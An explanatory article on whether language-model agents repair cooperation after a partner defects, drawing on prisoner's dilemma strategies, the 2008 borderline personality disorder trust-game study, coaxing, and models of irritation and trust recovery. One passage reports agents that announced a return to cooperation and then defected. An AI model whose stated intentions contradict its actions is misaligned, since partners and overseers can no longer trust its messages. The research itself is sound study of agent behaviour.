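# Do language model agents repair cooperation after a partner defects?

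## The games, the terms and the question

Two software agents trade every day. One sends a payment, the other sends data, and for several weeks both deliver. Then a payment goes out and no data arrives. The agent that paid has to decide whether to pay as usual the next day, withhold payment until the other agent sends the missing data, or stop trading with it.

Economists and psychologists study such situations with repeated games, in which the same players meet over many rounds and can see each other's earlier moves. Defecting means choosing the option that benefits oneself at the partner's expense when both could gain by cooperating. A defection, or an unexpectedly stingy move, can cause a rupture, a break in cooperation that the players had established or had reason to expect. Repair is the return to mutual cooperation and the moves that bring it about. Researchers have measured for some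 time how people repair cooperation. As software built on language models takes on more such dealings, the question is whether it also repairs cooperation and how closely its behaviour resembles people's.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in his computer tournaments around 1980, and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used them to test language models. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

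| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being exploited (0). The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns exploiting each other gives each player an average of 2.5 per round, which is also less than mutual cooperation.

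Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. Suppose that the game ends after each round with probability *w*, so that it lasts 1/*w* rounds on average, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. A player who always cooperates then earns 3/*w* on average. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 4 + 1/*w* in total. Cooperation is at least as good whenever *w* is one half or less. At *w* = 0.1, cooperating earns an average of 30 and defecting earns 14.

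If players know which round is last, those who care only about points have no reason to cooperate in any round. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so such a player defects there and expects the partner to do the same. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Experimenters therefore often don't tell players how many rounds there will be.

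### Strategies as four probabilities

A memory-one strategy sets the probability of cooperating based only on the previous round's outcome. It has four probabilities, one for each possible outcome, listed in this order: after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the partner, and after mutual defection. A separate probability covers the first move. Every strategy in the table except "always defect" opens by cooperating.

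| Strategy | Four probabilities | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, *q*, 1, *q*) | The same, but cooperate after a defection with probability *q* |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat the last move after a payoff of 3 or 5, change it after 0 or 1 |
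| Forgiver | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Defect only after being exploited |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Ignore what the partner does |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Ignore what the partner does |

Grim trigger needs only one round of memory. A player who has just defected is always in one of the last two situations, where the probability of cooperating is zero, so they defect again.

When two players who use the same rule have been cooperating and one defects by mistake, what happens next depends on the rule. Under tit-for-tat, the injured player defects in the next round while the offender copies the partner's earlier cooperation, and they continue to take turns exploiting each other. Under grim trigger, both defect from then on and earn 1 per round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the offender has just earned 5 and defects again, while the injured player has earned 0 and switches to defection.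 Both now earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes in the second round after the mistake. However, against a partner who always defects, a player using win-stay, lose-shift goes back to cooperating every other round and is exploited each time. The best value of *q* in generous tit-for-tat likewise depends on the payoffs and on how often partners make mistakes.

### The repeated trust game

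Psychiatric research on rupture and repair has mostly used another game, the repeated trust game. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) describe the usual version in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*. The same investor and trustee play ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends the trustee some amount *a*, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses an amount *b* to return. The investor finishes the round with 20 − *a* + *b* and the trustee with 3*a* − *b*.

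*The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder* (King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of a round that goes well. The investor sends all $20, the trustee receives $60 and splits it evenly, and each ends with $30. The investor has gained $10 and the trustee $30. If the trustee had kept everything, the investor would have been left with nothing. The investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum, so a smaller return is a loss and will probably lead to a smaller investment next time, which hurts both players. If the investor sends only $5, the two end the round with $30 between them, half of what they would have had if the investor had sent all $20.

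The same backward reasoning from the last round implies that a player who cares only about money, and expects the same of the partner, should never invest or return anything. Hula and colleagues point out that real players typically invest and return substantial sums.

The two games differ in ways that matter for any comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each either cooperates or defects. In the trust game, the investor chooses how much to send, and the trustee then chooses how much to return. Their positions are also unequal, because the investor can keep the 20 units by sending nothing, while the trustee earns nothing unless the investor sends something. Either player can therefore start a rupture, the trustee by returning little or the investor by suddenly sending little.

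Results do not always carry over between the two games, even among people. In *(Re)building Cooperation*, Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026) gave half of 318 participants a short exercise on why retaliating against a low investment can backfire. These participants then returned a larger share than the control group when they played as trustees in the trust game. The exercise had no such effect in a prisoner's dilemma played shortly afterwards. Researchers have tested language models mainly in the prisoner's dilemma, so much of the comparison between people and models uses results from two different games, and small differences deserve little weight.

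### What a language model agent remembers

A language model produces text in reply to text. A language model agent is a program that turns the model's replies into actions, such as a move in a game, a message or a payment. In many of the experiments, each action is a single letter.

The model usually keeps nothing from one request to the next, so its memory of a partner is text that the program puts into its prompt. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt contained the rules, the payoffs, each side's choice and points from the previous round, and a request for the next choice. For ten-round games, they listed every earlier round in the same way. They report that in an earlier experiment by Phelps and Russell, the prompt included only the latest round, so the agents had no access to older ones.

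An agent's history length is the number of past rounds it can see. An experimenter can remove a betrayal from an agent's record by shortening the prompt, which nobody can do to a human participant. This allows some tightly controlled experiments, but it also makes renewed cooperation ambiguous, because an agent may cooperate again either because it has forgiven the defection or because the defection is no longer in its prompt.

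### What computational psychiatry measures

Computational psychiatry fits mathematical models of learning and decision-making to people's behaviour, and compares groups of people by the fitted parameters. A common building block, which Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, explain in detail, is an expectation that a person corrects after each outcome:

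new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (outcome − old expectation)

The difference in the brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest outcome changes the expectation. Suppose an investor expects half of the tripled money back and receives a tenth of it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation falls from 50% to 46%. With a learning rate of 0.9, it falls to 14%, and the investor will probably stop investing.

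To fit such a model, researchers look for the parameter values that make a player's actual choices most probable. The models for the trust game contain more than a learning rule. Hula and colleagues' version includes how much a player minds coming out ahead of the partner, how many rounds the player plans ahead, and irritability, the tendency to retaliate after a disappointing move. The method is useful because it can separate causes that produce similar totals. An investor may send less because they have lowered their estimate of the partner or because they are temporarily angry, and how their investments change over the rounds can help distinguish the two.

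### Detecting, signalling, recalibrating

Researchers have divided trust into stages or steps in several ways. Abramov, Miellet and colleagues (2020), in *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, follow trust as it forms, dissolves and is restored. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) similarly divides trust between software agents into formation, breakage and recovery. Preti, Richetin and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder*, describe steps within one person, including perceiving the situation, judging the partner, acting, and learning from the result. The most useful processes for comparing people with models are detecting a betrayal, signalling repair and recalibrating trust.

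To detect a betrayal, a player must have expected something different from its partner. In the trust game, it needs some idea of a fair return or a normal investment to recognise a low offer as a betrayal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt tells the agent that its partner defected, but the defection may have been a mistake, a test or the start of steady exploitation. A player shows that it has detected a betrayal when it acts differently after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. If it acts the same, we cannot tell from its moves alone whether it missed the betrayal or chose to overlook it.

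Either player can signal repair, the offender by making amends and the injured player by cooperating instead of retaliating. A signal is usually credible because the sender gives something up to make it. After mutual defection, a player who cooperates alone gives up a certain payoff of 1 and gets 0 if the partner keeps defecting. The equivalent in the trust game is coaxing, in which a trustee repays a small investment generously to invite the investor to trust again. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes some language models that use cooperative moves in this way. Agents that can write to each other can also apologise, but an apology doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), some agents announced a return to cooperation and then defected, so studies need to measure messages and moves separately.

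Recalibrating trust means revising, over the following rounds, how far to rely on the partner. Abramov and colleagues built a game to observe this. Their 234 participants, all students, invested for 15 rounds with what they believed was another person. The partner was a program that returned 34 to 44% of the tripled sum for four rounds, 0 to 10% for the next three, and then 34 to 44% again. Three low returns in a row were hard to mistake for a slip. The researchers could then measure both how far investment dropped immediately and how quickly it recovered. A memory-one strategy cannot express this gradual recovery because its probabilities are fixed, so a player who follows one treats a first betrayal and a fifth in the same way. Estimating those four probabilities for each model therefore cannot show whether the model recalibrates trust.

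### The two extreme failures

Unconditional forgiveness means continuing to cooperate whatever the partner does. In the notation above, it is always cooperate, (1, 1, 1, 1). Against a partner who keeps defecting, it earns 0 each round and the partner earns 5.

Permanent withdrawal means never cooperating again after a rupture, whatever the partner does later. Grim trigger is its strictest form, since a single defection triggers withdrawal. If the defection was a mistake and the partner would have kept cooperating, the two end up with 1 each per round when they could have had 3 each.

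Detecting permanent withdrawal and detecting unconditional forgiveness require different partners. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation will reveal permanent withdrawal. Unconditional forgiveness shows only against a partner who keeps defecting, because after a single defection, a sensible player who overlooks it makes the same moves as one who would overlook any number. No finite game can prove that a player would never cooperate again, because a player who refuses to cooperate for the last eight rounds of ten might have relented in the eleventh.

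### Comparing moves is not diagnosis

Much of the human evidence comes from studies of people with borderline personality disorder. The US National Institute of Mental Health, in *Borderline Personality Disorder*, describes the disorder as a mental illness that severely affects a person's ability to regulate emotions, which can increase impulsivity and strain self-image and relationships.

Comparing a model's moves with a patient group's can show similar behaviour, but it cannot diagnose the model. A language model may fail to coax because its prompt told it to maximise points or left out the earlier rounds, and neither cause has a counterpart in a patient's history. Game behaviour does not identify the disorder in people either. Among the 29 studies that Preti and colleagues reviewed, some found that people with the diagnosis shared less money than the comparison group, and others found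 no difference.

Fitted parameters need the same caution. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five common tasks, none of them a trust game. The parameters were mostly stable when some of the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. But parameters that should have measured similar things in different tasks were generally unrelated, and only two of the five tasks showed any link with symptoms, which was weak. If "learning rate" does not mean the same thing in two tasks done by the same person, finding the same value in a person and a language model is weak evidence that they share a process.

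In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models contain computational structures of psychopathology and that running these structures produces the corresponding functions. They support this with a theory of how such computations are organised and experiments designed to test it. They also consider pattern matching and the imitation of a persona as explanations, and hold that these either complement their own account or fit the data less well. A run of defections in a prisoner's dilemma could neither confirm nor refute their claim.

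## How people coax a wary partner back: the 2008 trust game study

A trustee's income depends on keeping the investor willing to send money. King-Casas and colleagues recruited 55 people with borderline personality disorder and 38 healthy people of similar sex, age, education and verbal IQ to play as trustees, each paired with a healthy investor. The pairs played the usual ten rounds, and the investor received $20 in each round. According to NIMH, which helped fund the work, the players used linked computers and never met or spoke. A trustee could therefore reassure a nervous investor only by sending back more money.

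Investors began by sending just under half of their $20, whether their trustee was healthy or a patient. Investors paired with healthy trustees were still sending about as much at the end, but those paired with patients were sending only about 35%, or $7, by the tenth round. These figures are approximate because King-Casas and colleagues show the averages only in a graph, and the numbers here come from National Geographic's *Why cooperation is hard for people with borderline personality disorder*.

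Hula and colleagues reanalysed the same 93 pairs and found that the gap between what patients and healthy trustees returned was largest in round six. By about that round, average investments in the two groups had also diverged, and they stayed apart for the rest of the game.

The patients might simply have met less cooperative investors. To check this, King-Casas and colleagues recruited 68 more healthy investors, who played against a computer program that imitated either a patient or a healthy trustee. Cooperation broke down against the patient-like version. The games being compared were played by the same investors, so the trustee's behaviour was enough to cause the breakdown.

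The patients did respond to what their partners did. The researchers measured how closely the percentage change in the money one player sent followed the other player's last change. The link was as strong in pairs with a patient as in pairs without one, so they concluded that tit-for-tat behaviour was intact. But matching a partner's cuts keeps a decline going. To reverse it, one player has to send more than the other's last move seems to deserve, which an agent that always copies its partner would never do.

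### What counts as coaxing

King-Casas and colleagues measured coaxing only in rounds where the investor sent $5 or less. Investors usually open with much more, so the researchers took such a small sum as a sign that cooperation had broken down. They counted a trustee as coaxing if the trustee returned at least as much as the investor had sent, which is a third of the tripled amount.

Suppose the investor sends $5 and keeps $15. The trustee receives $15 and can divide it in these ways, among others:

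| Trustee returns | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | Coaxing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15 | $15 | No |
| $3 | $18 | $12 | No |
| $5 | $20 | $10 | Yes, at the minimum |
| $10 | $25 | $5 | Yes |
| $15 | $30 | $0 | Yes |

At the minimum, the investor only gets the $5 back, so the measure is looser than "generous" suggests. Some of what is counted as coaxing only spares the investor a loss.

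Returning $10 instead of $3 costs the trustee $7 in that round. Suppose the investor responds by sending $10 in each later round, and the trustee splits the tripled sum evenly. The trustee then keeps $15 a round, which is $3 more than if the investor had gone on sending $5 and receiving $3, and recovers the $7 in three rounds. If the investor goes straight back to sending all $20, the trustee keeps $30 and recovers the $7 in one round. The trustee gains nothing by coaxing in the last round, because the investor has no later round in which to send more.

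According to National Geographic, healthy trustees coaxed in about 45% of the low-investment rounds and patients in about 25%. King-Casas and colleagues reported that healthy trustees were almost twice as likely to coax. Since even the healthy trustees coaxed in less than half of these rounds, an agent that coaxed every time would be more forgiving than people are.

The paper also gives evidence that coaxing works. In the healthy pairs, investors sent more after a coaxing repayment than after a smaller one, and the difference lasted for up to four rounds. However, the trustees chose when to coax, and they may have done so more readily with investors who were going to send more anyway. If so, the comparison overstates the effect of coaxing.

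Hula and colleagues describe one pair in which coaxing came too late. The trustee, who had borderline personality disorder, returned little in round three, and the investor sent nothing in round four. The same thing happened in rounds six and seven. The trustee could not coax in round four or seven because there was no money to return. In round eight the trustee repaid generously, and the investor kept investing, but only small amounts. The trustee kept everything in round ten.

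### The missing response in the brain

King-Casas and colleagues scanned the trustees with functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They compared brain activity when the screen showed a small investment ($5 or less) with activity when it showed a large one (more than $10). In healthy trustees, the anterior insula, on both sides of the brain, was the only region that responded more strongly to small investments, and its activity increased as the investment got smaller. Earlier studies had linked this region to pain, bodily sensations, uncertainty and unfair offers.

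In patients, insula activity stayed about the same whatever the investor sent. This was true of patients with and without medication, and of a subgroup whose incomes matched those of the comparison group. The two groups differed only in this response to the investor's move. When trustees were deciding how much to return, the insula was more active before small repayments in both groups.

The patients may lack a warning. If the insula's response signals to a healthy trustee that cooperation is failing, someone without that response may miss the chance to repair it. Alternatively, the patients may have expected a low offer, and a trustee who receives the $4 they expected has no prediction error to react to. King-Casas and colleagues leave room for both explanations when they write that patients' social norms are disturbed or missing altogether. In their discussion, they settle on the second,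 arguing that no warning arose because low offers did not violate the patients' expectations.

The researchers also considered whether money mattered less to the patients, but thought this unlikely because earlier experiments had found that money motivates people with borderline personality disorder. Their evidence for low expectations was a questionnaire on trust in other people, on which patients scored well below the comparison group. Later studies also suggest that patients expect less of others. *Expectation of Selfishness From Others in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Lévay and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people. The patients shared as much money as the healthy people did, but expected more selfish choices from others. Unoka and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Preti and colleagues, found that patients made more pessimistic forecasts about a trust game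 than healthy people did.

None of these studies recorded what trustees expected from the investor in each round, so they can't distinguish between the two readings. If the patients expected little, large investments should have surprised them, yet their insula responded no differently to large investments than to small ones. The low-expectation reading therefore works only if the insula reacts to unpleasant surprises and not to pleasant ones.

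Some evidence better fits the idea of a weaker signal. Preti and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study by Fertuck and colleagues in which 16 patients and 17 healthy people judged the trustworthiness of faces. The patients' anterior insula was less active, even though the task involved no offers. However, the groups were small, and judging a face is very different from responding to a partner who has just cut an investment.

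A pseudonymous neuroscience blogger doubted that the scans could support either account. The Neurocritic's *Borderline … feels like I'm goin' to lose my mind* (2008) objects to reverse inference, which is inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region involved in many processes. It also notes that the insula result within the healthy group passed only a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.10). In patients, the same analysis found no brain region that distinguished small investments from large ones. Yet patients answered small investments with small repayments, so their brains must have registered the difference somewhere.

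The graphs of insula activity also probably make the difference between the groups look larger than it would in a new sample, because the researchers plotted the 115 points in the brain where the groups differed most.

The Neurocritic also suggests that patients may return little to punish a low offer, much as people in other games reject unfair offers at a cost to themselves. This explanation fits neither of the two readings, because a trustee who punishes a low offer has noticed it and minded it. It is closer to the irritability in Hula and colleagues' model.

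### Which findings held up

Doppelhofer, Löloff and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the idea that patients lack norms of fairness. In *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder*, they gave a set of economic tasks to 35 women with the disorder and 50 healthy women. They registered their hypotheses publicly after collecting the data but before analysing the choices. They expected the patients to share as much as the healthy women when they could divide money freely, but to retaliate more against unfair treatment and to judge fair offers as less fair.

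In the dictator game, each participant divided €10 with a stranger who had no say. In the ultimatum game, strangers offered participants between €1 and €6 out of €10, and if a participant refused an offer, neither side got anything. Participants also named the lowest offer they would accept. In a separate test of social value orientation, they chose between ways of dividing points. Higher scores on this test mean more concern for the other person's payoff.

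| Average result | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Given away in the dictator game | €4.46 | €4.78 |
| Offers refused in the ultimatum game | 36% | 40% |
| Lowest acceptable offer | €4.06 | €4.28 |
| Social value orientation | 32.4 | 35.6 |

Only the difference in social value orientation was statistically significant, and narrowly so (p = 0.043). Doppelhofer and colleagues attribute this difference to an unusually prosocial comparison group. The patients refused slightly fewer offers than the healthy women did, so the expected retaliation did not appear. When the researchers pooled four studies of the ultimatum game, they again found almost no difference (*d* = 0.05). The 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.38, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

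Both groups also rated equal splits as fairest and rated offers as less fair the more unequal they were. People with no norm of fair exchange would not answer this way, so the result counts against the 2008 study's stronger suggestion that such norms might be missing altogether. The result is still consistent with low expectations, since someone can think an offer unfair and still expect to receive it.

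The battery could not test coaxing because participants dealt with each stranger only once. They had no relationship to repair and could gain nothing later by being generous. Doppelhofer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found differences in games with many rounds, and that single encounters may miss them.

Results from repeated games are mixed. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 20 patients and 20 healthy people, which Preti and colleagues also review, Saunders and colleagues found that patients were worse at establishing mutual cooperation and did not play tit-for-tat. This fits poorly with the 2008 study's finding that patients' reciprocity was intact. Liebke and colleagues made patients the investors and had the trustee cooperate for five rounds, then keep everything (the rupture), then cooperate again (the repair). Abramov and colleagues report that patients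 and healthy people in this study invested similar amounts on average during both the rupture and the repair. If patients invested less at any point, it was while the trustee was cooperating.

In Abramov and colleagues' own experiment, with the 234 students and the programmed trustee, students who reported more borderline traits reduced their investments while their new partner was still behaving well. After the run of low returns, they invested more rather than withdrawing permanently. A single measure of trust averaged over a whole game can hide two opposite changes like these. However, the students played for course credit, and the researchers measured traits with a questionnaire and did not diagnose anyone.

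Several later studies have also found wariness towards new partners and low expectations of other people, but not a general tendency to retaliate. The difference in coaxing remains largely untested, because in these studies' repeated trust games the patients, or the students with borderline traits, played as investors rather than trustees. The figures of 45% and 25% come from the original 93 pairs, and Hula and colleagues' analysis does not independently confirm them because it uses the same games. The figures are a useful reference point for language model agents, but not a precise human norm.

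### Teaching trustees not to retaliate

Psychotherapists already try to teach this kind of repair. In a commentary on the 2008 study, quoted by the British Psychological Society, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg noted how well the study matched dialectical behaviour therapy, which aims to build skills for managing relationships. One of the therapy's techniques, opposite action, means acting against an urge when following it would make things worse. Guennouni and colleagues based their short exercise on this technique.

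The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and the researchers did not select them for any diagnosis. Each played two 15-round trust games as the trustee. They were told that the investors were people, but each investor was a program fitted to the choices of real investors. The program moved between states of low, medium and high trust, with probabilities that depended on whether it had made a profit or a loss in the last round. Generous repayments could therefore lead to larger investments later. Once, late in each game, the program sent only 2 of 20 units regardless of its state. In the second game, it had been sending about 11 just before this drop.

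Between the games, half of the participants did the exercise. They wrote down how they would respond to a low investment, then read arguments for responding kindly instead of punishing the investor. The other half solved anagrams.

In the second game, the exercise group returned 47.4% of what they received and the anagram group 41.4%. The gap was widest, at 13 percentage points, when the forced low investment arrived. The exercise group returned 9 points more at that moment than in their first game, and the anagram group returned 4 points less. The share of retaliators, people who returned less than 30% on average from the low investment onwards, rose from 21% to 37% in the anagram group. It rose from 17% to 20% in the exercise group, a change small enough to be chance.

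Generosity cost the trustees little when cooperation broke down. Two units become six when tripled, and 13% of six is less than one unit. The experiment shows that people will hold back from retaliating when restraint costs them little, but a trustee facing heavier losses might retaliate.

The exercise seems to have changed people's behavior more than their feelings. After the exercise, the group's repayments depended less on what the investor had sent, but a small investment spoiled their mood as much as before, according to the emotion ratings they gave in every round. The exercise also did not change how they judged the investor, compared with the anagram group.

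It is less clear how much of the effect came from the therapeutic technique. Guennouni and colleagues told people fairly directly what to do, and they acknowledge that some may have just followed the instruction. They did not preregister the study, and only the exercise group had to reflect on their feelings in every round, which may itself have encouraged restraint. Similarly, if an agent's prompt recommends forgiveness, renewed cooperation may show only that the agent follows instructions.

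The exercise had no detectable effect in the prisoner's dilemma that followed. The partner in that game was another program, which played tit-for-tat except for one forced defection in round four. Cooperation fell sharply after that defection in both groups. The text of the exercise had covered only the trust game, and the prisoner's dilemma lasted only seven rounds, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a small difference.

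These participants also reported their borderline traits in a questionnaire, but the traits did not predict who stayed at the lowest level of repayment after the forced low investment. This result does not support a simple link between borderline traits and failure to coax. However, the participants came from the general population, and nobody has yet given the exercise to patients like those in the 2008 study.

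## How anger and lost trust are modelled in people

An earlier mathematical model of the trust game included what players learned about each other but left out anger. Hula and colleagues added anger and fitted the new model to data from the 93 pairs in the 2008 study. Other researchers have modelled how people form opinions of a partner.

### What a calm player wants and expects

To keep the calculations manageable, Hula and colleagues rounded every investment to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units. They rounded every repayment to nothing, a sixth, a third, a half or two thirds of what the trustee had received. They assumed that players care about money but may dislike ending a round ahead of the partner, which they call guilt:

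utility = own payoff − *g* × (own payoff − partner's payoff)

The subtraction applies only when the player is ahead, and *g* can be 0, 0.4 or 1. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee has 60 to divide. The last three columns show what each division is worth to trustees with different levels of guilt.

| Trustee returns | Trustee keeps | *g* = 0 | *g* = 0.4 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
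| 0 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In a single round, a trustee with *g* = 0.4 still does best by keeping everything, but only by a small margin. When *g* is above 0.5, an even split is best.

Real players don't always choose the best option, so the model turns values into probabilities:

probability of an option = e^(*β* × its value) ÷ the sum of e^(*β* × value) over all options

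A higher *β* makes choices more consistent. With *β* = 1/3, the trustee with *g* = 0.4 would keep everything 52% of the time and split evenly 7% of the time.

These figures do not account for future rounds. In the model, players look one to four rounds ahead, so even a trustee without guilt may repay generously to attract more investments. A generous repayment is therefore only weak evidence of good character, and the investor has to work out which kind of trustee made it.

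Players change their opinion of a partner gradually. Each player begins with a count of 1 for each of the partner's three possible guilt levels, so all three levels start out equally likely. After every move, the player adds to each count the probability that a partner with that level of guilt would have made it. Suppose the probability of a generous repayment is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at the three levels, from lowest guilt to highest. After such a repayment, the counts become 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, and the estimated chance that the trustee has high guilt rises from 33% to 41%.

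Players also differ in how deeply they reason about each other. The simplest investor learns about the trustee but assumes the trustee has no plan. A more sophisticated investor considers that the trustee may know the investor is watching and may be building a good reputation to exploit later.

Some investors hold money back throughout the game, however well the trustee behaves. To capture this, Hula and colleagues added risk aversion, *ω*, which changes the value of money the investor keeps:

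investor's payoff = *ω* × (20 − *a*) + *b*

When the trustee splits evenly, each unit sent brings back 1.5. An investor without guilt whose *ω* is 1.6 values each unit kept at 1.6, and so sends nothing even to a fair partner, despite being neither angry nor suspicious. The model can distinguish this investor from an angry or suspicious one because *ω* stays the same for the whole game, while anger and beliefs change from round to round.

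### The switch into irritation

An irritated player in the model stops planning ahead, feels no guilt and ignores everything learned about the partner. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange*, which uses the same model, adds that such a player no longer considers what the partner is thinking. The player then usually invests or repays close to zero.

Players can be partly irritated. The irritation weight *v* runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the two ways of playing:

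probability of a move = (1 − *v*) × calm probability + *v* × irritated probability

Every player starts with *v* = 0. When the partner's move is worse than expected, *v* rises by the player's irritability, *ζ*, and when it is better, *v* falls by the same amount. Irritability can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A player with irritability 0 never gets irritated, and a player with irritability 1 becomes fully irritated after a single disappointment.

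Hula and colleagues simulated a pair in which the investor had an irritability of 0.5. In round two, they forced the trustee to repay little when the investor expected half, which raised the investor's *v* from 0 to 0.5. If a calm investor would send nothing 5% of the time and an irritated one 90% of the time, an investor at *v* = 0.5 would send nothing 47.5% of the time, the average of the two.

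In round three, the investor retaliated, and this trustee raised its estimate that the investor was irritable from an initial 50% to 58%. More irritation would cost both of them money, so the trustee repaid more than the investor expected in round four. The model produced this coaxing without a separate rule for it. The repayment brought *v* back to 0, and the trustee avoided irritating the investor again until the very end of the game.

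The researchers then repeated the simulation with players who did not know that partners could be irritable. The trustee missed the chance to make amends in round three, the investor's *v* reached 1, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game. Ten rounds are also too few for such a trustee to learn otherwise, because its count for "not irritable" starts at 400, against 0.1 for each of the four irritable types, and each round adds at most 1 to any count.

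Hula and colleagues assumed in their model that players do not foresee their own irritation, because earlier research had found that calm people are poor at imagining how they will act when upset.

### How well the model fits

An earlier version of the model, without risk aversion or irritation, overestimated investments in the pairs with a patient by about 30%. It also largely missed sudden breaks. For the pair described earlier, whose investor sent nothing in rounds four and seven, it produced those zeros in 11% and 13.5% of simulated games, compared with 43% and 53% for the full version.

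The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version assigned to the moves people made. Hula and colleagues report the figures in the last row, and those in the two rows above it can be calculated from the likelihoods they give.

| Version | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20% | 20% |
| Without risk aversion or irritation | 27% | 32% |
| With risk aversion | 38% | 39% |
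| With risk aversion and irritation | 43% | 47% |

Risk aversion improved the model's fit to investors' behaviour more than irritation did. Much of what looks like distrust in an investor may therefore be a steady reluctance to risk money.

The full model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person, which Hula and colleagues call uncomfortable. They measured the fit on the same choices they had used to set the parameters, so the model would probably predict new games less well. However, they could broadly recover the parameters from simulated games in which they knew the true values, and the full model scored better than the other models on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

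### Who gets irritated, and who fails to notice

Hula and colleagues expected patients with borderline personality disorder to differ from healthy trustees either in irritability or in awareness of the partner's irritability. The difference they found was in awareness, with patients more likely to be completely unaware that an investor might be irritable. More patients than healthy trustees also had no guilt. Neither result would have remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

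The researchers then called a trustee "perilous" if they had either trait. This described 60% of patients and 29% of healthy trustees, a difference that did remain significant after the correction. Once the researchers sorted trustees this way, patients and healthy people no longer differed in average investments or repayments. The category could explain the lack of coaxing in the 2008 study, since a trustee who doesn't recognise an investor's growing irritation has no reason to make amends. But Hula and colleagues devised it after looking at the data, and it needs testing on new players.

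Irritability itself did vary with family background in a much larger group. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (Reiter, Hula and colleagues, 2023) studied 570 people aged 14 to 24 at the start. Participants played ten rounds as investors against a program that imitated healthy adult trustees, and played again about a year and a half later. Of the model's seven parameters, only irritability was linked to reported family adversity after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.005). Those who reported more adversity were more irritable on both occasions.

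They did not invest less overall. Investments generally rose with age, but more slowly among participants with more adversity. The effects were modest, and many participants had an irritability of zero. The study relied on participants' memories of their families. Most participants reported little adversity, so the study can't show what severe adversity does.

Reiter and colleagues distinguish strategic retaliation, which is meant to teach the partner a lesson, from irritated retaliation, in which the investor no longer considers how the partner will react. A strategic investor stops retaliating once the lesson has worked. Both kinds can produce the same immediate move, so counting retaliations, in people or in software, doesn't separate them.

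### Trust that rises after a betrayal

Abramov and colleagues used a simpler statistical model to track trust through a 15-round game in which 234 students each had 100 units to invest per round. Returns were low in rounds five to seven, but students saw each return only after investing, so the effects appeared one round later. The model estimates a separate trend for each phase of the game and a jump at each transition between phases.

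The students started by investing about 46 units on average and cut this by about 21 after the first low return. When the partner became fair again, they restored roughly half of the cut at once and then added a little over one unit per round. The model's estimate of the average in the last round is about 42 units, so most but not all of the trust had returned.

The table gives the estimates adjusted for gender and performance on a short reasoning test. The right-hand column shows how each estimate changes for a student with 2.3 more borderline traits out of ten (one standard deviation).

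| Change in investment | Average student | With 2.3 more traits |
|---|---|---|
| Per round with a fair partner (rounds 1–5) | −0.1 | 1.1 lower |
| After the first low return (round 6) | −20.7 | No clear difference |
| Per round during the violation (rounds 6–8) | −0.8 | 2.3 higher |
| After the first fair return (round 9) | +10.6 | 3.8 lower |
| Per round during restoration (rounds 9–15) | +1.3 | No clear difference |

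Students with nine or ten traits even reduced their investments when the partner became fair again. Abramov and colleagues call the pattern paradoxical because trust fell with a fair partner and rose with a treacherous one. They had expected students with more traits to build trust more slowly in every phase.

One of their explanations is that students with more traits may have sent more during the violation to coax the program into better returns, and stopped once they got them. Another is that the sudden return to fairness made them suspicious. The program's rate of return did not depend on what students did, so the experiment can't show whether coaxing would have worked.

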